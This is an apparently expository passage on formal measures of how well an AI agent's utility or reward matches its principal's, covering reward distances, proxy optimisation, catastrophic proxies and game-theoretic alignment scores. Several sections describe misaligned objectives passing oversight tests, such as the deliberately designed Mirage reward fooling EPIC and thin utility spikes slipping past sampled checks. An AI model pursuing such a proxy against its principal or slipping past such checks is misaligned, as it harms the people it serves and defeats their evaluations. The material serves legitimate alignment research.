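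The same comparison works for gambles over w, x, y and z. H's utilities span a range of 10, and the largest loss that the tie-breaker can cause by choosing one gamble over another is 1. For the stretched agent the largest loss is 4, as when it chooses x over a gamble that gives an almost 80% chance of z and w otherwise. For the spiked agent it is 10, when that agent chooses w over z. As fractions of H's range, these losses are 0.1, 0.4 and 1, while the distances between the normalised functions are 0.12, 0.54 and 1.39. Each loss is between 0.7 and 0.85 times the corresponding distance. For the other three agents in the table, the multiple is between 0.5 and 1.

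EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Soundness requires a bound that grows with the gap between H's best and worst returns, but EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards. Large rewards for transitions that never happen can therefore raise the bound without widening the gap. EPIC is not complete because, as Gleave and colleagues themselves observe, no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in arbitrary environments. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states, all policies are equally good and none incurs a loss.

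STARC avoids this by using the environment's transition probabilities, but the distance it gives then applies only to that environment. If H plans to deploy A in an unfamiliar environment, H may reasonably prefer EPIC's stricter definition of equivalence.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance using Euclidean norms, and 0.873 for a STARC distance using the sum of absolute values as the norm. Combining EPIC's canonical step with two versions of the max norm lowered the correlation to 0.052, so the choice of norm can matter more than the choice between EPIC and STARC.

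Estimating the distance was less successful in a continuous environment. In a simulated robot-arm reaching task, a shaped copy of the true reward was estimated to be at a distance of about 0.90 when the true distance was 0, and the reversed reward at 1.71 when the true distance was 2. The shaped copy would therefore score 0.55 on the IA scale. The estimates were probably inaccurate because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all errors positive. They still put the four tested reward functions in the expected order, so they could be used to rank candidates but not to certify that a candidate is equivalent to the true reward.

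### Experiments on random delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues tested whether more alignment leaves principals better off. They varied individual alignment, the agents' alignment with one another, each agent's skill at pursuing its own aims, and the agents' ability to cooperate. In the main experiment, they changed one measure at a time and held the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes and recorded the principals' average utility over all results consistent with the agents' abilities.

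The principals' average utility rose with each of the four measures. Sourbut and colleagues judged alignment more important than ability in these games, because coordinating is easy when there are few outcomes. The same overall pattern held in further runs with up to a thousand outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1, although the paper's theoretical limits on the principals' losses became looser.

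For a single H and an A that maximises its own utility, the limit on H's loss takes a simple form:

loss ≤ 4K·m(U_H − c(U_H))·(1 − IA)

K is a constant that converts the norm into a bound on the largest difference at any one outcome. It equals 1 for the Euclidean norm, so with H's length of √51, the formula bounds H's loss from the stretched agent at 7.6, while the true maximum is 4. For the spiked agent the bound is 19.9, which is uninformative because H's utilities span only 10.

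Sourbut and colleagues drew each utility function from a normal distribution and then rotated it until it had the required score, which tends to spread the disagreement over all the outcomes. Their experiments support the measure for this kind of disagreement. But real agents may agree on almost every outcome and differ sharply on a few, as the spiked agent does, and an average over random games gives little information about such agents.

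Sourbut and colleagues also tested whether an observer could estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes. Using 100 random games of various sizes, with up to 10,000 outcomes, they found alignment much easier to estimate than the agents' abilities. An observer can estimate alignment by applying the same formula to the sampled outcomes alone. But estimating ability requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and the alternatives may never appear in the data.

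This result assumes that the observer sees both agents' utilities for every sampled outcome. An observer who sees only the agents' choices must first infer their utilities, and the experiment does not test that step. A sample can also miss rare outcomes. If w makes up 1% of the cases, a random sample of 50 leaves it out about 60% of the time, and the spiked agent then looks perfectly aligned.

### Which outcomes count, and how much

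The correlations in the table weight all four outcomes equally, and other weights can reverse the order of the candidates. If w gets a weight of 1% and the other three outcomes get 33% each, the spiked agent's score rises from 0.30 to 0.81, while the stretched agent's stays at about 0.74. The spiked agent then counts as better aligned, even though it prefers H's worst outcome to all the others.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose we split z into two outcomes that differ only in a detail neither agent cares about. With five equally weighted outcomes, the spiked agent scores 0.38 instead of 0.30, although no one's preferences have changed. D5 does not rule this out, because it covers only changes to the utilities, not to the list of outcomes.

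Sourbut and colleagues generally give every outcome some weight, rather than only the outcomes that are likely to occur, such as those that self-interested agents would reach in a game. Which outcomes occur depends on the agents' abilities, and they want to keep alignment separate from ability. In their view, the outcome of a game does not change how far two sets of preferences disagree. Giving every outcome some weight satisfies D2, because a distance of zero then requires agreement on every outcome, but it leaves open how much weight each outcome should get.

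Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC's sensitivity to this choice in a maze where a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They sampled transitions from a policy that acts at random, from an expert policy, and from a mixture of the two. The distance between the true reward and each of four learned reward functions varied by less than a factor of two across these samples, and the order of the four stayed the same. The distances also predicted performance. Training on the two closest reward functions, with distances of at most 0.1, led to returns of about −5.5, near the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Training on the other two, with distances of 0.4 to 0.9, led to returns of −27 and −31.

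They then designed a reward function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random policy and the expert rarely go there, so the EPIC distances measured with them were only 0.017 and 0.00005, smaller than those of any learned function. Yet a machine trained on Mirage got a return of about −30. The difference showed up only with the mixture, which gets past the wall and then wanders, and which gave a distance of 0.397.

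Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions broadly. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies a problem with this for learned reward functions. EPIC's canonical step uses combinations of states and actions that may never have occurred in training, where a learned reward function can be badly wrong. The paper's alternative, DARD, draws the next states in its averages from the environment's transition probabilities, although one of its three averages can still include transitions that the environment does not allow. Skalse and colleagues report that DARD comes with no bound on regret and that, in their random environments, it predicted regret about as well as EPIC, with a correlation of 0.782.

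Later papers still use correlation but differ in their coverage. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies comparisons in which few of the possible transitions are available, and it describes EPIC using the same canonical form and correlation-based distance. In the 2026 work on correlated proxies, a reference policy determines the coverage, so a reward function like Mirage can pass the test if that policy rarely visits the state where Mirage differs from the true reward.

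## What a nearly aligned agent does when it optimises

The spiked agent agrees with H about x, y and z, but it rates w, H's worst outcome, at 11 instead of 0. It therefore chooses w whenever w is feasible. Its agreement with H about the other three outcomes then does not help H, because the agent chooses only the outcome it rates highest.

Under the strict form of order-preserving alignment, when outcomes are certain, A's favourites are always among H's, so H loses nothing when A picks one. Looser definitions let A ignore some of H's value variables, disagree with H about a few outcomes, or trade the variables off at different rates. Under these definitions, how much H can lose depends on where A's utility is highest, not on how closely the two agree on average.

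### Proxies that omit variables

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* assumes that U_H strictly increases in every value variable, while the proxy U_A strictly increases in some of them and does not depend on the others. A state s lists the variables' values, each of which has a lower bound. Resources are limited, so s is feasible only if its cost C(s), which also strictly increases in every variable, is at most zero. A starts from the current state and changes the world gradually until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

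If this process settles on a final state, every omitted variable is at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, A could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a variable that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two variables, happiness (a) and beauty (b). H's utility is a + b, the resource constraint is 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, and neither variable can be negative. A maximises a proxy, happiness alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. H's best feasible state has a and b both at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. A chooses a = 4.25 and b = 0, where H's utility is 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), H's utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

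The loss would be larger if b could fall further. If its lower bound were −10, A would lower b to −10, because this raises a from 4.25 to 4.32, and H's utility would be about −5.7. The main theorem of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* generalises this. For each utility level u, consider the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give H at least u. Suppose that all these sets are *compact*, which here means closed and bounded, so that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are infeasible or give H less than u. Then for any proxy that omits a variable and any level u, A eventually brings H's utility down to u or below, provided the omitted variable's lower bound is low enough. Conversely, if this conclusion holds for every such proxy and level, the sets are compact. Diminishing returns tend to make the sets compact, because each further gain in a proxy variable then loses H more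 utility than it adds.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. U_H is the sum of the four variables, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where U_H is 16. As A moves resources into revenue and engagement quality, U_H can rise to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. In the paper's simulation, H also gained at first and later lost, whichever two variables the proxy contained.

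### Neth's objections

Neth accepts the result about omitted variables but argues that compactness does not explain when proxies fail. One reason is that compactness is too weak to guarantee failure. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, yet if the world starts at (2, 2), A raises H's utility from 4 to 4.25 because b cannot fall below its lower bound of zero.

In another way, compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Replacing a + b with 1/(1 + e^−(a+b)) keeps H's ranking of states but confines H's utilities to between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, although A still goes to the same corner, which H still likes less than (3, 3).

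Neth proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some omitted variable is above its minimum in the current state, and every feasible state where that variable is at its minimum is worse for H than the current one. If the condition holds and A's optimisation settles on a final state, H ends up worse off than at the start. Actual Balance depends only on H's ranking of states. It holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

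Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain. A is already known to minimise the omitted variables, so the condition adds only that H would regret this. But people can judge case by case whether it holds. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. The condition holds there if no number of papers could make up for their having no significance, which is plausible.

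Neth also points out that the model covers only *subset proxies*, which omit some of H's variables. A proxy could also include all of H's variables in a simpler formula, such as a + b when H's utility is a weighted sum with unknown weights, or use a different variable that correlates with what H wants. The result about omitted variables extends to correlated proxies, because its proof assumes only that the proxy increases in its own variables, not that U_H does. If H cares only about a, and the proxy is b, A drives a to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

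### Holding variables fixed and changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In the first, A must leave the omitted variables unchanged. If the proxy is H's own utility function with those variables fixed at their current values, any increase in the proxy raises H's utility by the same amount.

In the second remedy, H checks on A at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because A might ruin an omitted variable for a negligible gain on the proxy before the first check, so H's safest choice is to switch A off immediately. The remedy works better if A is efficient, meaning it takes resources from omitted variables only to spend them on the proxy.

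With an efficient A, the proxy should contain the variables with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility that H gains per unit of cost. Small changes that raise the proxy then also raise U_H. In the recommendation example, a variable at level s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so at (1, 1, 7, 7) the sensitivities are 1/2 for revenue and engagement quality and 1/14 for the other two. The designer's proxy is therefore right until the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where H should switch A off. But the guarantee can fail well before H's utility reaches its maximum. At (1, 1, 1, 9.8), H has a utility of only 12.8 out of a possible 20, but the three most sensitive variables are tied, so no proxy with two variables is sure to help.

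Combining the remedies solves this. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive variables, and A does not change the others, the process converges to H's best feasible state. The proof assumes that H's utility is concave and the cost convex, so the process cannot get stuck at a local peak.

Neth objects that the combined remedy requires H to measure every variable and its effect on H's utility, when people use proxies because some variables are hard to measure. The remedy also requires A to hold constant things that nobody can measure. Neth more modestly suggests optimising the best available proxy until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. H then needs to know only whether its utility is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have other causes. A must also allow H to switch it off.

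### Optimisers and catastrophic utility functions

Cross and colleagues respond to Neth's point about subset proxies by studying proxies that include every variable. They also study two tests based on how often A and H disagree. In all three cases, researchers check that A's utility function passes a test of similarity to H's, then let A optimise the world with increasing power.

An *optimiser* takes A's utility function, a starting probability distribution over outcomes and a number k, the optimising power, and returns a new distribution. It must satisfy four conditions:

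- At k = 0, the distribution stays as it was.
- Raising k never lowers A's expected utility.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below A's highest utility approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, A's expected utility approaches its highest value.

The last two conditions are equivalent if A's utilities are bounded. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each outcome o by e^(k·U_A(o)) and then rescales the results to sum to one.

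For a number η below H's highest utility, A's utility function is *η-catastrophic* for H if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives all outcomes some chance, H's expected utility ends up at or below η as k grows. If η is H's lowest utility, A's utility function is called *catastrophic*. With finitely many outcomes, A's utility function is η-catastrophic exactly when H values each of A's favourite outcomes at η or less.

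The spiked agent is catastrophic, because its only favourite is w. The indifferent agent is not η-catastrophic for any η, because an optimiser could move all the probability to z while meeting all four conditions. The definition is demanding because it requires the harm to occur under every optimiser. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* interprets this as letting the humans choose how A optimises, which should favour them. A theorem that catastrophic proxies exist is therefore stronger than under a looser definition. However, a test that excludes every catastrophic proxy may still pass agents that would reach H's worst outcome under some optimisers.

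### Disagreement about a few outcomes

The first test applies to a finite set of outcomes, with both agents' utilities on a common scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). A passes if its utilities differ from H's on at most a fraction β of the outcomes.

Suppose H isn't indifferent between all the outcomes and rates none of them at 1. Then a catastrophic utility function can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of outcomes. With a smaller β, A must give every outcome the same utility as H does. Once β reaches 1/|X|, A can rate H's worst outcome at 1 and match H's utilities on all the others.

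In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction with two approaching trains. H assigns 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A assigns the same values except for the crash, which it rates at 1. If the Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four outcomes equally likely, H's expected utility changes as follows:

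| Power k | If A optimised H's utilities | If A optimises its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The error reduces H's utility only slightly in absolute terms at low power, but at k = 50 a crash is more than 99% likely. Larger junctions need much stricter tests, because the number of settings doubles with each switch. With 20 switches, A would have to agree with H on all 1,048,576 settings.

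The result is less bleak if H rates some outcomes as perfect, at 1. If A only raised its rating of the worst outcome to 1, that outcome would tie with the perfect ones, so A also has to lower its rating of every perfect outcome. If H assigns at least three different values, a catastrophic A can pass only if β is at least (n + 1)/|X|, where n is the number of perfect outcomes. With 9 perfect outcomes among 100, the threshold is 10%.

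This makes the threshold depend on the scale. If the values 0, 4, 4 and 10 become 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, H rates z as perfect, and a catastrophic A must differ from H on two of the four outcomes. If they become 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, a catastrophic A need differ on only one. H's preferences are the same in both cases. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the numbers directly requires a calibrated scale, and their second test avoids the problem by normalising.

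### Thin spikes

In the second test, the outcomes form a continuous space, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Each utility function is continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A passes if, for an outcome drawn from some sampling density, the probability that its utility differs from H's by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for any positive α and β, however small, a catastrophic utility function can pass.

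The proof builds one from H's utility function in three steps. For example, suppose outcomes are points on the line from 0 to 1, and let U_H be the point's position, so that H's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Let α be 0.1 and β be 0.02, and let the test draw points uniformly.

1. Raise all of H's utilities below 0.05 to 0.05, and lower all those above 0.95 to 0.95. No utility changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
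2. Add a spike at H's worst outcome. Between 0 and 0.005, let U_A fall steeply from 1 to 0.05.
3. Add a dip somewhere else, so that A's lowest utility is 0. Between 0.995 and 1, let U_A fall from 0.95 to 0.

A differs from H by more than 0.1 only inside the spike and the dip, which together cover 1% of the line, so A passes the test. A is highest only at point 0, where H is lowest, and in this example A is lowest where H is highest. An examiner who tests 100 random points has about a 37% chance of missing both the spike and the dip. Making them thinner would let A pass a stricter test.

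The theorem depends on sampling from a density, which gives any single point a probability of zero. If H had a unique worst outcome and the test always checked it, A's utility could not peak exactly there. But it could peak arbitrarily close by, so H's utility could still end up as close to 0 as we like.

Distances that average over outcomes have the same weakness, because a large difference on a few outcomes adds little to an average over many. The measure of individual alignment gives a bound on H's loss, but the bound still allows a large loss because it includes the length of H's utility function, which generally grows as more outcomes are added.

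A limit on the largest difference at any single outcome does protect H. If U_A and U_H never differ by more than ε, H loses at most 2ε from A's choice: A may overrate its pick by ε and underrate H's favourite by ε. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a tighter bound, which can be written as

loss ≤ max U_H − max U_A + max(U_A − U_H)

For the spiked agent, this gives 10 − 11 + 11 = 10, exactly what H loses. The bound shows that overrating outcomes is more dangerous than underrating them. A can underrate most outcomes without harm if it rates one good outcome about right, but overrating a single bad outcome may be enough to make A choose it.

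*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* acknowledges that limiting the largest difference excludes the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit in practice. A change in a tiny region can greatly alter the largest difference, so a test would have to cover every outcome.

### When A cares about all of H's variables

The third test requires A's utility to increase in all of H's value variables, which makes A's utility a tradeoff proxy. A thin spike in that utility then cannot raise an outcome above one that dominates it, so A's favourite feasible state must lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible states in which no variable can increase without another decreasing.

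Cross and colleagues prove that H has no stronger guarantee than this. If the feasible set is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if H values some point on the frontier at η or less. Here the frontier includes limits of feasible states. To prove that such a point is sufficient, they construct a surface that touches the feasible set only at that point and treat it as a contour of A's utility function. Every other feasible state then lies on a lower contour.

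The worst case is therefore the frontier point that H values least. On the quarter disc where a proxy of a + 2b gave H 80% of its maximum, that point is (0, 1), which gives H 45%. The proxy a³ + 2b increases in both variables, yet it is maximised at this point.

In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. One tradeoff proxy is highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum, so including satisfaction in A's utility function does not ensure that A provides any.

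The severity of the worst case depends on the shape of the feasible set. If a and b can each reach 1 independently, the frontier is the single point (1, 1), and every tradeoff proxy leads to H's best outcome. At the other extreme, let the feasible set be a rhombus with corners (0, 3), (1, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 2), and let U_H = 3a + b and U_A = a + 3b. A chooses (0, 3), which is H's worst feasible state, with U_H = 3. Such a total catastrophe requires a state that neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. If A could discard some of b, then (0, 2) would also be feasible and worse for H than (0, 3). Cross and colleagues consider both kinds of shape unnatural, so the usual case would lie between them.

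### How likely a catastrophic proxy is

The three results from Cross and colleagues concern whether a catastrophic proxy exists, not whether training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Mirage, a reward function on which some EPIC comparisons fail, fits this view, since Gleave and colleagues had to design it deliberately.

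Estimating the risk requires a probability distribution over the utility functions that training might produce. Trained models tend towards simple functions, so one could give simpler functions a higher probability. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and choosing a suitable language can make the probability of catastrophe as high or as low as one likes. The estimate would need a language in which the functions with short descriptions are the ones a real training method tends to produce.

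Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, go beyond an existence result, using a different model in which both H's utility function and the environment are random. They compare how well H does under an agent that acts with no information and under a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal. For example, an untrained robot falls over, while a superintelligent one with a random goal might rearrange the whole world. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, so a catastrophe need not be H's worst outcome. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed proxy that judges only outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about H's utilities. The argument relies on the capable pursuit of an arbitrary goal being much worse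 for H than aimless behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting A's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value to H. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as the *quantilizer* that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of its actions instead of taking the one it ranks highest. If the spiked agent picked at random from the top half of its four outcomes, w and z, H's expected utility would be 5 instead of 0.

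Quantilizers are more effective against thin spikes. Suppose the agent with a spike at point 0 is a quantilizer that picks at random from its top 10% of points. It lands in the spike about 0.5% of the time, and H's expected utility is about 0.94. The protection weakens as the spike gets wider or the top fraction gets smaller. If the agent picked from its top 0.01%, it would always land in the spike.

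## Alignment between players in a game

Often A and H both act, and the result depends on both choices. Game theory describes such situations with a *payoff table*, which lists each player's utility for every combination of choices. A player's *strategy* is either a single choice or a set of probabilities for picking among several choices.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player can cooperate or defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

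| | H cooperates | H defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. Defecting is A's best response whether H cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), and the same is true for H. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

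The players' interests partly agree, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But each would most like to defect while the other cooperates.

### Turner's question

In a *constant-sum game*, the two payoffs add up to the same number in every cell, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails. A pays H 1 if the coins match, and H pays A 1 otherwise. In a *common-payoff game*, both players get the same payoff in every cell, as when two people want to meet and don't mind where.

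In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked how to place any two-player game between these extremes. He suggested several requirements for a measure of alignment:

- Constant-sum games should get the lowest score and common-payoff games the highest.
- The measure need not be symmetric. If A always cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and H always defects, it seems reasonable to call A aligned with H but not H with A.
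- Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should not change the score.
- The score probably has to depend on the strategies played, because different parts of a table can give the players different incentives.

Together, the requirements about extremes and rescaling mean that any game with U_A = aU_H + b for a positive a must get the highest score, and any game with U_A = −aU_H + b must get the lowest. However, no measure can satisfy the requirement about extremes in a game where both players get 1 in every cell, because that game is both constant-sum and common-payoff.

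### Correlation of payoffs

One answer was to use the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the cells of the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players' payoffs have a mean of 2.25. Going through the cells row by row, A's deviations from the mean are 0.75, −2.25, 2.75 and −1.25, and H's are 0.75, 2.75, −2.25 and −1.25. The products of the matching deviations sum to −10.25, and each player's squared deviations sum to 14.75, so

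ρ = −10.25/14.75 ≈ −0.69

The correlation between U_A and U_H is 1 when U_A = aU_H + b and −1 when U_A = −aU_H + b, where a > 0. Multiplying either function by a positive constant does not change it. Correlation also determines individual alignment when the distance between normalised utility functions is Euclidean.

Turner and Jacob Stavrianos, who was working with him on the question, had already considered correlation. Turner found it unsatisfactory because it is symmetric and takes no account of what the players do. It also gives every cell equal weight, so cells that sensible players would never reach can determine the score. This happens in the following game:

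| | H goes left | H goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes up | 10, 10 | 9, 0 |
| A goes down | 0, 9 | 8, 8 |

Up is A's best response to both of H's strategies, and left is H's best response to both of A's. The players therefore reach the top left cell, which is the best one for both. Yet the correlation is about −0.29, because of the two cells in which one player gets 9 and the other gets 0.

A natural fix is to weight each cell by the probability that the players reach it. Stavrianos and Turner tried this with covariance, which is correlation without the division that removes units. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. If each player defects with probability 1/2, the covariance is −1. But if both players choose with certainty, they reach only one cell, so their payoffs don't vary and the covariance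 is 0 in any game.

### Kosoy's ratio

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that starts from what A does. Hold H's strategy fixed at s_H and let A play s_A. A's alignment with H is then

(U_H(s_A, s_H) − worst) / (best − worst)

where *worst* and *best* are the lowest and highest expected payoffs that A could have given H by playing some other strategy against s_H. The ratio is 1 if A does as well by H as it can and 0 if it does as badly.

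Suppose H cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A can give H 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so the ratio is (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1 if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. If H defects, A can give H 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and the ratio is again 1 or 0, respectively. If A cooperates with probability q, the ratio is q in both cases.

The ratio also applies when H has no choice to make. It then measures where A's pick falls between H's worst and best feasible outcomes. The spiked agent agrees with H about x, y and z but likes w, H's worst outcome, most. Its ratio is 1 when it chooses among x, y and z, and 0 when w is also available.

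The formula does not include A's payoffs. Kosoy suggested accounting for them through an assumption about A's strategy, such as that A plays a best response. Under that assumption, the ratio is 0 in a constant-sum game, where A's best response gives H the least, and 1 in a common-payoff game, where it gives H the most. Without the assumption, the ratio can be 1 even in a constant-sum game, if A deliberately loses. Turner had not expected this but thought it correct, and he accepted the ratio as the solution to his problem. He described the ratio as a measure of *impact alignment*, which compares A's effect on H with the best and worst effects A could have had.

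A commenter, gjm, objected that the ratio rates a single action, while "aligned" describes agents and incentives. An agent aligned with H should tend to act in H's favour over a wide range of situations, and one favourable action doesn't establish this. One could treat everything A ever does as a single game, in which A's strategy is its whole program. But a high ratio in that game would just mean that A's behaviour has high expected utility for H, which one could require without the formula.

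This objection is right about what the ratio fails to show, as the spiked agent's two scores illustrate. But the ratio adds to H's payoff a comparison with what A could have brought about, so A gets no credit for H's good luck and no blame for harm it could not prevent.

### When A cannot affect H

If nothing A could do would change H's expected payoff, the best and worst payoffs A could give H are equal and the ratio is 0/0. For example, suppose A and H are hunters who each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, a stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. If both choose hare, H gets 3 whatever A does, so the ratio is undefined and can't show that both would do better by hunting stag together.

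Kosoy pointed out that the ratio is undefined at the equilibrium of matching pennies, a game that was supposed to exemplify complete misalignment. Both players show heads half the time, so H's expected payoff is 0 whatever A shows. Kosoy proposed letting A choose after seeing H's move. A then always shows the other side of the coin, and the ratio is 0.

Turner suggested setting the ratio to 1 whenever the denominator is 0, because an A that cannot affect H cannot act against H's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave it undefined, because such an A could equally well be called perfectly aligned or perfectly misaligned. Matching pennies supports Kosoy's view. If A shows heads, its ratio is 1 when H shows heads 51% of the time, since matching is then more likely than not, and 0 when H shows heads 49% of the time. At exactly 50% the denominator is 0, and no value assigned there would make the ratio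 continuous.

### Harth's comparison of orderings

Rafael Harth proposed measuring A's alignment with H by comparing two rankings of A's possible actions, one by H's resulting utility and the other by A's. Both rankings assume that H chooses second and responds in its own interest. The score is the similarity between the rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two actions and no ties, it is 1 if the rankings agree and −1 if they disagree.

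In the prisoner's dilemma, H defects whichever action A takes. H then gets 5 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects, so H prefers that A cooperate. A gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so A prefers to defect. Because they rank A's two actions in opposite order, the score is −1, the lowest possible.

Harth's measure need not be symmetric. In his example, each player picks 1 or 2. If A picks y and H picks x, let

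U_H = x + y and U_A = y − x

Both A and H want y to be 2, so A is perfectly aligned with H. But H wants x to be 2 while A wants it to be 1, so H is perfectly misaligned with A. Kosoy's ratio matches these results if both play best responses, with a value of 1 for A and 0 for H. The correlation of the payoffs is 0, which doesn't show that only one player's interests favour the other.

The measure ignores the size of gains and losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would still be −1 if A gained almost nothing by defecting and H lost a great deal. Matching pennies is also a problem for the measure. If H chooses second, H wins whatever A shows, so both rankings are a single tie and there is no order to compare.

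Another answer was to count how often the players' best responses coincide. A's best responses are the cells that are best for A given each of H's actions, and H's are defined the same way. A's alignment is the share of A's best responses that are also H's, which is one half in the prisoner's dilemma. A critic replied with a game in which one cell pays the players 1 and 0.5, another pays them 0.5 and 1, and the others pay nothing. Both players have those two cells as their best responses, so the score is 100%, but they disagree about which one to aim for.

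### Comparing total payoffs

Stavrianos and Turner's own proposal compares three totals. The sum of the players' payoffs in the cell they reach cannot exceed the largest sum in the table. That sum in turn cannot exceed the total they would have if each could get its own highest payoff at once:

actual total ≤ largest total ≤ sum of the players' maxima

They attribute the gap between the actual and largest totals to poor coordination, and the gap between the largest total and the sum of the maxima to misalignment. Their measure of alignment is the negative of the second gap:

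largest total − sum of the players' maxima

In the prisoner's dilemma, the largest total payoff is 3 + 3 = 6 and each player's maximum is 5, so the measure is 6 − 10 = −4. If both defect, their total is 2, which is 8 less than the sum of their maxima. Of this shortfall, 4 is due to poor coordination and 4 to misalignment.

In a common-payoff game, the cell with the highest payoff is best for both players, so the measure is 0, its highest value. In a constant-sum game, every cell has the same total, so coordination cannot raise it, and the whole shortfall is due to misalignment. In matching pennies, for example, the measure is 0 − 2 = −2.

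The measure is also 0 whenever some cell is best for both players, even if their interests conflict everywhere else. For example, if both players in the prisoner's dilemma had a third strategy that gave each of them 10 when both used it and 0 otherwise, the measure would rise from −4 to 20 − 20 = 0, however unlikely the players were to find it. Stavrianos and Turner acknowledge this sensitivity to implausible windfalls. They think any measure that ignores the strategies played will have it, and they do not claim that theirs is the only correct measure.

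Their measure also depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling all payoffs in matching pennies changes its score from −2 to −4, the same score as the prisoner's dilemma. Rescaling only one player's payoffs can change which cell has the largest total payoff.

A related answer rescales the players' actual total payoff so that 0 is the smallest total in the table and 1 is the sum of the players' maximum payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores are 0 for mutual defection, (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.375 if only one player defects, and 0.5 for mutual cooperation. The score depends on the players' strategies, but both players share it. A commenter objected that a player who cooperates with a defector is perfectly aligned with the defector, while the defector is not aligned with the cooperator at all. The proposer replied that alignment means both players getting what they want at once, which the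 prisoner's dilemma does not allow.

### Interests and conduct

The four main answers give very different verdicts on the prisoner's dilemma:

| Measure of A's alignment with H | Prisoner's dilemma | Symmetric | Unaffected by rescaling | Depends on strategies played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff correlation | −0.69 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kosoy's ratio | 1 if A cooperates, 0 if A defects | No | Yes | Yes |
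| Harth's comparison | −1 | No | Yes | No |
| Total-payoff measure | −4 | Yes | No | No |

Correlation, Harth's comparison and the total-payoff measure describe the players' interests. They use only the payoff table, so they give the same score whatever the players do. Kosoy's ratio instead describes A's conduct. If A always cooperates, its ratio is 1 even though its payoffs have a correlation of −0.69 with H's, because A can serve H despite their conflicting payoffs.

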